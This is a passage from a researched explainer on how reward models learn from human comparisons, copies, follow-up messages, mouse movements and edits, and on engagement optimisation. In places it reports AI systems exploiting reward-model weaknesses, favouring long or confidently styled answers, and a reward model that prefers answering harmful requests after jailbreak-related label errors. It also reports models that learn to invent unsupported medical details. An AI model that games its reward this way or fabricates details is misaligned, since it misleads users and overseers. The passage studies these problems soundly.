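OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group that had supplied no training data agreed on 77.3%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest. After discussing them, they agreed on about 95%. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of chatbot responses.

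If labellers' errors are independent, 72.6% agreement implies that each is right about 84% of the time. The same calculation for the Cornell experiment gave about 85% for skip-above pairs and 94% for the judges. So an explicit judgement can be as noisy as a good implicit one. This doesn't mean that clicks are as accurate as OpenAI's labels, because two search snippets are probably easier to compare than two long answers.

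People don't always repeat their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The sample is small, and the task, judging how a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone, may be unusually subjective.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs on average, and all three agreed on 57.8%. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these judgements, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has nearly reached it. That bound seems too low. A model that always sided with the majority would match all three experts when they agreed and two of them when they split, so it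 would match an individual expert about 86% of the time.

Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets because of how their developers processed the judgements. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The Nvidia dataset has a kappa of 0.89, but only after its developers kept the three judgements that agreed most and removed the most disputed comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for an earlier Nvidia dataset, HelpSteer2, with the disputed items restored. For MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements for each pair, the kappa was 0.268.

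Filtering out workers may not improve the reward model. In *Learning to summarize*, leaving out those who agreed least with the researchers did not help. Another option is to review their annotations. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness ratings (kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after extensive quality control, which included at least two human reviews of every annotation.

### Disagreement that isn't error

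Annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these pairs and found that most of the disagreements came from taste or unclear prompts, whereas the Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one true score. In the MultiPref sample, response length played a part in 38% of the disagreements and errors in only 14%. In one disagreement, the responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long.

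A single score can't represent two groups who want different things. If 60% of people prefer the long answer and 40% the short one, the best-fitting scores rate the long answer slightly higher. A system trained to get high scores will tend to write long answers for everyone.

Reward models often don't learn even this small difference correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that the models favoured one response about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed. One large public model gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed, and 76% when most had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual judgement instead of the majority's choice did not solve the problem. Predicting a range of scores for each response, to reflect different people's views, made it easier to tell pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

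OpenAI could afford only one judgement per pair for most of its data, and a single judgement cannot show whether labellers disagree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a pair in which each summary got 11 votes, and another pair on which the vote was unanimous. With only one labeller, both pairs would have produced the same kind of record.

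### Strength and coverage

Like a click, a plain pairwise judgement doesn't show how much better the chosen item is, or whether either item is good, but developers can ask annotators for this information. Nvidia's annotators either rejected both responses or chose one of six options, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". During training, a "much better" judgement counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

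The strength of a preference is useful partly because it indicates reliability. In the three-day repeat test, people stood by 73.9% of the preferences they had first rated "much better", but only 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the strong preferences. In *Learning to summarize*, low-confidence judgements helped less than confident ones but were still worth including in the training data.

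Pairwise judgements also cover very few of the possible comparisons. A search engine usually shows only ten results, but a chatbot could give countless answers to a prompt. Nvidia's annotators compared two answers to each prompt. All the answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores a newer system that writes differently. Developers can collect new comparisons of the system's latest answers during training. Christiano and colleagues found that this improved performance and stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

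### Order, length and style

Position affects human annotators much less than it affects people who click on search results. Nvidia's scale ran from −3 (strong preference for the first response) to 3 (strong preference for the second), and the average judgement was −0.003. The Cornell students usually clicked the top link even when the judges had no preference between the top two. Showing the responses in random order removes most of the remaining bias, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used random order for its final evaluation.

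AI judges have a stronger position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) presented each pair of responses to several AI judges in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first both times for 15.0% of pairs, and whichever came second both times for 4.2%. The bias towards the first response appeared for every criterion and language tested. A developer can detect it by asking about each pair twice, with the order swapped, which costs far less with an AI judge than with a person.

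Length is harder to correct for. *BA-DPO* (2026) analysed MultiPref and found that when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people favoured the longer one by 2.7 to 1. They favoured responses with formatting such as headings and bullet points by the same ratio. But a longer answer may be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs in which one output was designed to be better, and people preferred that one 66.9% of the time. About two thirds of this advantage over chance was associated with length. The better outputs were usually longer, however, so the study can't show how much of the effect was bias.

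The clearest sign of harm comes from *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compared how AI models answered clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and higher preference scores were associated with lower ratings on the criteria most relevant to safety.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of annotators' written justifications for their choices referred to stylistic factors such as politeness, and takes this as evidence that its guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. Annotators may also have been unaware of what influenced them. Wang and colleagues built on the same guidelines, and their reward model for English still learned to favour length. It preferred a correct answer to a flawed one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the flawed answer was longer. A reward model trained from the same language model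 on their dataset's multilingual comparisons fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the bias depends heavily on the data.

A confident tone might also win votes. *compar:IA* lists tone among the superficial cues that voters may rely on, but doesn't measure its effect. Instructions to labellers can have the opposite effect. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

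### Comparisons and ratings

Many researchers expect comparisons to be more reliable than ratings, because a person doesn't have to decide what "4 out of 5" means. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this on German-to-English translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Fourteen students compared 400 pairs of translations, and 16 others rated the same 800 translations from 1 to 5. The paper measures reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

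| | Comparisons | Ratings | Ratings adjusted for each rater's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.282 |
| Agreement with oneself on repeats | 0.509 | 0.401 | 0.401 |

Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but the difference was not statistically significant. They disagreed with one another about equally on both tasks. Ratings did better than comparisons after the researchers corrected for students who rated generously, harshly or at the extremes. No equivalent correction exists for comparisons.

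Ratings were also easier to learn from. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each model to improve a translation system. The system's BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. The study used so few judgements that this is weak evidence against comparisons in general.

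*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found the opposite in a task about aesthetic quality, where people agreed more when comparing than when rating. Some raters gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and others 81%. Comparisons probably help most when people have no shared idea of what each score means.

### How well reward models predict people

InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferences of the labellers whose judgements trained it 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Newer models do better on some tests, but accuracy depends heavily on the material. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of responses from a public chatbot comparison site, leaving out ties. Depending on the subject, a proprietary model picked the response the human judge preferred 72% to 88% of the time, and a public one did so 57% to 71% of the time.

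*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct or appropriate answer out of four, which avoids disputes about taste. The best model it lists scored 84.1% overall, against 25% for guessing, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". One part of the test uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks that the model doesn't prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than it prefers either to a wrong answer.

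The company Skywork AI trained that top-scoring model on a combination of human and AI judgements. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) began with 40 million existing pairs, many of which language models had labelled. People checked a small set carefully. In the large-scale stage, the researchers sent a pair to AI judges only if its existing label contradicted their current reward model, and they gave the judges similar examples with human labels to guide the choice. They kept 26 million pairs in total. On a test of real human preferences, the resulting model was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 59% to 64% for earlier public reward models of the same general type.

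AI judgements are cheap and consistent. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. But judges that share a bias, such as favouring the first response, can agree and still be wrong. In an early round of the Skywork project, letting AI judges filter the data without human examples raised the reward model's average test score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

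How the people worked also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators judge three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

| What annotators had | Gain in average test score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines, AI assistants and running code | 3.2 |

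The annotators who saw only the conversation and the responses were already making "full" pairwise judgements. Most of the benefit came from giving annotators a way to check whether the responses were correct.

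## Reward models trained on what chat users do

The skip-above rule needs a list, but most chat pages show one response at a time. A user who likes that response has not skipped another one, so there is no losing item to pair with it. Some products do show lists, such as the Qwen App's three suggestions, but the main answer usually appears alone. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of preference: whether users copy a response, what they type next, how they move the mouse and their eyes, and how they edit the text.

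### Copies

Someone who copies a response probably found it useful, but someone who doesn't copy it may have been satisfied too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* deals with this ambiguity through a method called ImplicitRM, which models a copy as a product:

copy = satisfied × acts

Here "satisfied" is 1 if the user is happy with the response, and "acts" is 1 if the user would copy a response they liked in this situation. This is the examination model from search, with "acts" replacing whether the user saw the result. The two variables divide responses into four groups. Suppose users copy 20% of responses of a certain kind. The last two columns of the table show how the uncopied responses would divide under two explanations of that figure.

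| Satisfied? | Acts? | Copy in the log? | Share of uncopied responses if 50% satisfy and 40% of users act | Share if 80% satisfy and 25% of users act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| No | Yes | No | 25% | 6% |
| Yes | No | No | 37.5% | 75% |
| No | No | No | 37.5% | 19% |

ImplicitRM trains two estimators on the text of the prompt and response. One gives the probability s that the user is satisfied, and the other gives the probability a that the user acts. If the user did not copy the response, the probability that they were satisfied anyway is

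q = s(1 − a) / (1 − sa)

With s = 0.5 and a = 0.4, q is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. For a copied response, q is 1. The satisfaction estimator then learns by minimising

−[q ln s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s)]

so an uncopied response counts as 37.5% good and 62.5% bad, instead of entirely bad. The other estimator has a matching loss, and the method recalculates the group probabilities as both improve. This is essentially the regression EM method from search.

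The paper proves that the loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. In the example, q averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, which is the true rate of satisfaction. But the group probabilities come from the estimators, and the other explanation, with s = 0.8 and a = 0.25, is equally self-consistent and gives an average q of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. Both explanations predict copies 20% of the time, so no amount of data on copies can distinguish them. The formulas are also symmetric, so the two estimators would fit the log equally well if they swapped roles, and the copies alone don't determine which one measures satisfaction.

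Developers of search engines have the same problem, but they can assume that propensity depends only on rank and measure it by moving a result to another rank. In chat, the propensity to copy and satisfaction both depend on the prompt and response. A developer could separate the two by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, but that requires explicit judgements again.

The experiments used three public datasets with explicit grades and scored each model by R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

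| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| BPR | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Best of the other methods on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Propensity weighting helped little here because the researchers' version still counted uncopied responses as bad. ImplicitRM's advantage over the crude method was greatest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of good responses were copied and about 0.10 when 90% were.

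The researchers turned the grades into good and bad labels and used these to simulate copies, rather than collecting copies from real users. UltraFeedback's grades came from GPT-4, so that column doesn't measure agreement with people. The method was motivated by the paper's claim that people often copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation. The simulation left out this difference, because the chance of a copy depended only on whether the response was good. That makes satisfaction much easier to recover, since the copy rate of clearly good responses reveals the propensity for all the others.

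The default version of ImplicitRM had another advantage because it took its description of each response from an existing reward model and trained only two small networks on top. But the method also helped with ordinary language models, raising R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.48 to 0.75 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.69 with LLaMA2-7B. The researchers also used the reward models to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, an AI judge rated 92.6% of the chatbot's answers safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% for the crude method and 90.6% for the best alternative. Treating silence as ambiguous therefore seems better than treating it as rejection, but the experiments don't establish that copying by real users indicates how satisfied they are.

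### Follow-up messages

A user's next message can be more informative than a copied response because the user may say what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) divides such feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the response left out.

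Estimates of how often people give this feedback vary widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT models, and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and found feedback in 18%. The difference is too large to be chance and probably comes from how the papers define feedback. For example, Liu and colleagues might count a request for more detail on step three as a complaint about missing information, while Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign that the user is engaged.

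Language models can also miss feedback that people recognise. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it flagged 36% of the messages that annotators had marked, and only 61% of its flags were correct. Peng and colleagues used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and found few errors when they checked a sample by hand.

Copies provide no clear negatives, whereas follow-up messages provide few clear positives. In the sample of 10,000, 17% of messages were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues looked for more positives by adding a category for engaged follow-up questions. They also counted a neutral message as positive if the user had sent a positive one on a similar topic within two turns, which added about 12,000 examples. They then discarded the remaining neutral messages, leaving 186,000 responses with one of four labels:

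1. The user rejected the response.
2. The user corrected an error in it.
3. The user engaged with it.
4. The user was explicitly satisfied.

Discarding the neutral messages creates its own selection bias. When a response solves the user's problem and the user moves on to something else, that response usually doesn't enter the training data.

### Training on levels instead of pairs

These labels apply to single responses, so WildReward, the resulting reward model, does not use the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates three probabilities for each response: that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of three ordinary yes-or-no losses, and the score is

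1 + P(label above 1) + P(label above 2) + P(label above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. The method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming they are equally spaced.

WildReward's scores should be comparable between prompts, unlike a Bradley–Terry model's, because a 4 means a satisfied user whatever the question was. On 948 held-out WildChat responses, it was much better than pair-trained models at scoring responses that users liked above responses that other users disliked. But the test labels came from the same procedure as WildReward's training labels, which gave it an advantage over the other models.

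On standard tests, WildReward had mixed results against eight public reward models, most of them trained on preference pairs.

| Test | WildReward (8 billion parameters) | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6 | 64.4 |
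| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a model can pick the correct answer despite misleading differences in style and length. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward does well there because real users complain about long, wrong answers. This is plausible because someone who tries to use an answer may discover a mistake that a paid annotator would miss. However, WildReward was also built on Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind many of its rivals, and there is no pair-trained version of Qwen3 to compare it with. The comparison also leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which predicted human preferences much better than earlier pair-trained models.

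Reward models trained on the same amount of data did better when the messages came from ten times as many users, so a broad public may have an advantage over a small group of annotators. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to choose training examples for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Llama's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the researchers used a reward model trained on pairs.

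### Complaints about correct refusals

Some users complain because a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. They then trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward without this correction.

| Safety test | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is harmful | 90.4% | 28.5% |
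| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the model almost always preferred an answer to a refusal, which made it more accurate on harmless requests and dangerous on harmful ones. Scores for chat, mathematics and code changed by no more than about one point, so a developer who checked only ordinary tasks would have missed the problem. Peng and colleagues give no margins of error, and such a large effect from so few labels is worth replicating. One likely reason for the large effect is that refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found them in less than 3% of responses, so a few hundred wrong labels could be a large part of what the model learns about refusing.

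Praise can mislead a model in the same direction. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. Reading examples, they found users who praised chatbots for going along with improper requests. Some used praise to encourage the chatbot while trying to "jailbreak" it, meaning to get it to break its safety rules. Correcting unfair complaints about refusals would not remove these examples.

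### Using what the complaint says

A developer can also use a complaint to write a better answer and train on that. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini replace responses that users had complained about. It wrote one version from the original request alone and another after also seeing the complaint and the response that prompted it. On data from another public collection, LMSYS, a reward model that could see the complaint preferred the second version 48% of the time, compared with 19% for a reward model that saw only the original request.

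Liu and colleagues then trained small language models to imitate each kind of answer. The table gives the results for the WildChat data. An AI judge assigned the scores.

| Training | Vicuna 7B, short questions | Vicuna 7B, complex questions | Mistral 7B, short questions | Mistral 7B, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 26.0 | 3.1 | −19.0 |
| New answers from the request alone | 6.4 | 28.0 | 5.8 | 51.7 |
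| New answers that used the complaint | 6.9 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 31.8 |

(The short questions are from MT-Bench and the complex ones from WildBench, which have different scales.)

The complaints helped with short questions and hurt with complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that complex requests usually spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the original request with a vegan recipe would learn to give one to everyone who asks for pasta. When a language model checked real complaints for this problem, it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

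Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the automatic judges are also at fault. They planted errors in 2,000 good responses, for example by replacing one software library with another, and had two language models revise them with and without feedback that explained the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model, and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. Yet when an AI judge saw only the request and the larger model's two revisions, it preferred the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, with the rest tied. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time.

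Their explanation is that a model that cannot find an error without help is also poor at noticing when someone has fixed it. They tested this on revisions in which the smaller model had corrected an error only because of feedback. The larger model picked the corrected version 88% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, and 72% when it could not.

This weakens the case against learning from complaints but doesn't overturn it. On real conversations, the judge chose the larger model's better revision only 34% of the time. But "better" meant that another AI judge thought the revision had addressed the complaint, and that judge barely agreed with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised only individual responses and did not train a model on them. However, the AI judge's failure to recognize corrections doesn't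 explain why vegan pasta is the wrong answer for most people.

### Mouse and eye movements

Most users don't copy a response or comment on it, but nearly all read some of it. Chang and colleagues recorded how people read responses in a dataset, IFLLM. They paid 59 online workers to question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia, and tracked their mouse movements and, by webcam, roughly where they looked. In 695 cases, the worker saw two responses side by side and said which was better.

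Reward models given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The responses came from good language models and rarely contained obvious errors, so they were hard to tell apart from the text alone. A classifier that used the workers' behaviour was right 64% of the time. People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read more of it. The mouse data was more useful than the eye-tracking data, as removing it lowered accuracy to 61%, while removing the eye-tracking data lowered it to 63%. People have to move the mouse over a long response to scroll through it, so the mouse's position shows roughly where they are reading. It is much less informative for short responses.

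The 64% figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the test cases. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

The classifier still depends on explicit judgements, because it learned what reading behaviour means from the workers' stated preferences. It also can't score a response that nobody has read, so it can't replace a reward model during training, when the system writes thousands of new responses. It can label responses that people have already seen, and a developer can then train on those labels. Chang and colleagues did this with eight small language models. An AI judge scored the models' answers out of ten, and training on labels from the mouse data raised the average by 0.35 points. Labels from a text-only reward model raised it by 0.12, and the workers' own choices by 0.11. This probably doesn't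 mean that predicted preferences are better training data than stated ones. The comparison wasn't equal, because the predicted labels came with a degree of confidence that the training method could use, and the workers' choices didn't.

### Edits

When a chatbot drafts an email and the user rewrites part of it, there are two texts to compare again. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, apply Shivaswamy and Joachims's coactive learning to this case, treating the edited text y′ as better than the draft y. After each edit, or in practice each batch of edits, the model changes to make y′ more likely and y less likely, using the loss

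−ln σ(β ln[π(y′)/π₀(y′)] − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)])

where σ is the logistic function used in BPR, π is the probability that the current model gives to a text, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with β ln(π/π₀) as the score. The method is called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), and it needs no separate reward model.

As in coactive learning for search, the feedback always goes against the system's output, but users can correct anything the system has learned wrongly when they see new drafts. An unedited draft gives no preference pair, since it may have been perfect or the user may have given up on it.

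Tucker and colleagues also extend Shivaswamy and Joachims's bound on regret beyond weighted sums of features. The new bound holds for any method of learning from pairs, but it depends on how many mistakes the method makes, with each mistake weighted by how much it matters. Nobody has a simple formula for this weighted count for a large neural network.

The experiments used a second language model in place of the user. The system improved even when this simulated user sometimes replaced only the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of a summary. It also improved after the share of pairs that ranked the worse text higher had risen above 35% for summaries and 45% for a chatbot. These wrong pairs arose when the simulated user could not improve on the draft and returned its best attempt, so the two texts in many of them were probably similar in quality. A real user who makes a draft much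 worse, perhaps by pasting in the wrong paragraph, would do more damage.

GPT-4 preferred summaries from the system trained on a simulated user's edits over those from the original system 67% of the time. This fell to 56% when the simulated user instead chose between two of the system's drafts, as in ordinary pairwise judgement. Unlike a choice between two drafts, an edit can introduce something that the system would not have written.

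### Preferring an edit or imitating it

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to learn from users' edits: training the model to prefer the edited text to the original, to imitate the edited text, or to minimise the number of changes users make. Imitation works well if users fix everything, but if they fix only a little, the model learns to write texts that are still far from what they want.

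They assume that an edit produces the ideal text with probability at least γ, and that users are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse. Each round of editing then leaves at most 1 − γ of the distance between the texts and the ideal. That is at most a fifth with γ = 0.8, but with γ = 0.1 it can be as much as nine tenths, and imitation can't be relied on to do better than the edited texts. Learning from preferences doesn't have this limit, because it uses only the direction of the change.

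The experiments used simulated users with hidden tastes, such as a liking for bullet points. Thorough users edited a draft to match all of their tastes, while partial users edited it to match only some. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do after training, relative to the length of the response.

| Training | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
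|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

(The column headings give the kind of user whose edits the model learned from. Lower is better.)

As the theory predicts, imitation did much better on summaries when it learned from thorough users. In one case, preference training left users with more work than no training did, apparently because the models started repeating themselves. Combining imitation and preference training was far better for summaries but not for emails. Misra and colleagues therefore also tried a bandit method that chooses among the trained models while people use them. It came close to the best result in every column without being the best in any.

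### Edits that add what the system could not know

All these methods assume that the system could have written the better text. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one change that the system's input did not support, such as the addition of something the clinician had noticed but not said aloud. The edited note is better, but training a model to write such details without access to the facts teaches it to invent them.

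Real edits of this kind are not public, so Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise AI-written hospital summaries to match those that clinicians had written for the same patients. They then trained three small language models to imitate the revised summaries. After training, the models' summaries shared more medical terms with the clinicians' versions, but all three models became less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5.

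Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to find and undo the unsupported changes before training. Filtering kept much of the improvement and most of the accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. For eight patients, they judged the original model more faithful than the one trained on raw edits, and for nine, they judged the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the original. The filter's decisions matched clinicians' judgements on about 78% of changes for one of the models.

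These experiments tested only imitation. Training on a preference for the edited note over the draft could teach the same habit, because the clinician prefers the note with the extra finding, and the pair doesn't show that the system couldn't have known about that finding.

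## What systems learn when they are optimised for clicks or approval

Weighting clicks and swapping results both give a better estimate of what people would click if they saw everything. Suppose a news site corrects for position bias and finds that 60% of readers would click a celebrity gossip story and 30% a science story. If most of those who click the gossip story later wish they hadn't, the 60% is still a correct measure of clicks, but not of what readers want. Collecting more clicks would narrow the margin of error around 60%, but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to what readers would choose on reflection.

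### Why longer visits can mean less happy users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could assume the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. Online platforms face the same problem as the host, because they see how much people consume but not whether they are glad they did.

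The paper models a user with an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to visit the platform at all. During a visit, it can decide to leave only when the last item did not appeal to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a feed:

- v is the average value of an item while the user still wants more.
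- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item makes the user carry on without deciding to, which the paper calls *moreishness*.

At first the user gains v − W from each item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that they have had enough, but they stay until an item fails to hook them. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs them W. Therefore

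items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, the user stops visiting. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Update that holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| Update that is harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
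| The same, slightly harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

The first two updates both raise the average visit from 9 items to 14, so a developer who tested them by session length would rate them equally. They also produce the same distribution of session lengths, so recording more visits wouldn't distinguish them. This is because a visit consists of two independent waits, one governed by q and the other by p, and exchanging the two numbers only exchanges the waits. In the last row, a small further increase in p makes the user quit altogether, although engagement had been rising until then.

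The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy, so none of this depends on greed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all items have about the same value. When the two goals conflict, the most engaging content must either be more moreish than the most valuable content or hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

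To tell the updates apart, the platform needs other data, such as how satisfied people say they were after a visit. With the update that holds people's interest, satisfaction keeps rising with the length of the visit. With the update that makes the platform harder to leave, satisfaction peaks at about nine items, and visits of more than 21 items leave people worse off on average. Longer visits from fewer people are also a warning sign, because people decide on reflection whether to come back. If many people leave as soon as the platform suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse.

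The model is purely theoretical, and its users are unusually self-aware in that they correctly predict what an average visit will be worth to them. People who underestimate how long they will stay would presumably keep visiting even when it harms them, so the platform would lose the warning it gets when people quit.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each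 person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

| Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
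| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Political tweet is hostile to the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

(The hostility row needs care: participants rated whether the author expressed hostility towards the author's own political opponents, who could be on the reader's side.)

All the differences are statistically significant. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so their behaviour clearly favoured it. When asked, they preferred it only slightly overall, and preferred the alternative for political tweets. The gap is modest, and the small positive figure for all tweets suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want.

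Milli and colleagues then simulated a third ranking, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so collected. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Even on reflection, people may prefer to hear mostly from those who agree with them. The researchers greatly reduced hostility, without showing people more from their own side, by breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile, but that rule reflects the designers' values as well as the users'.

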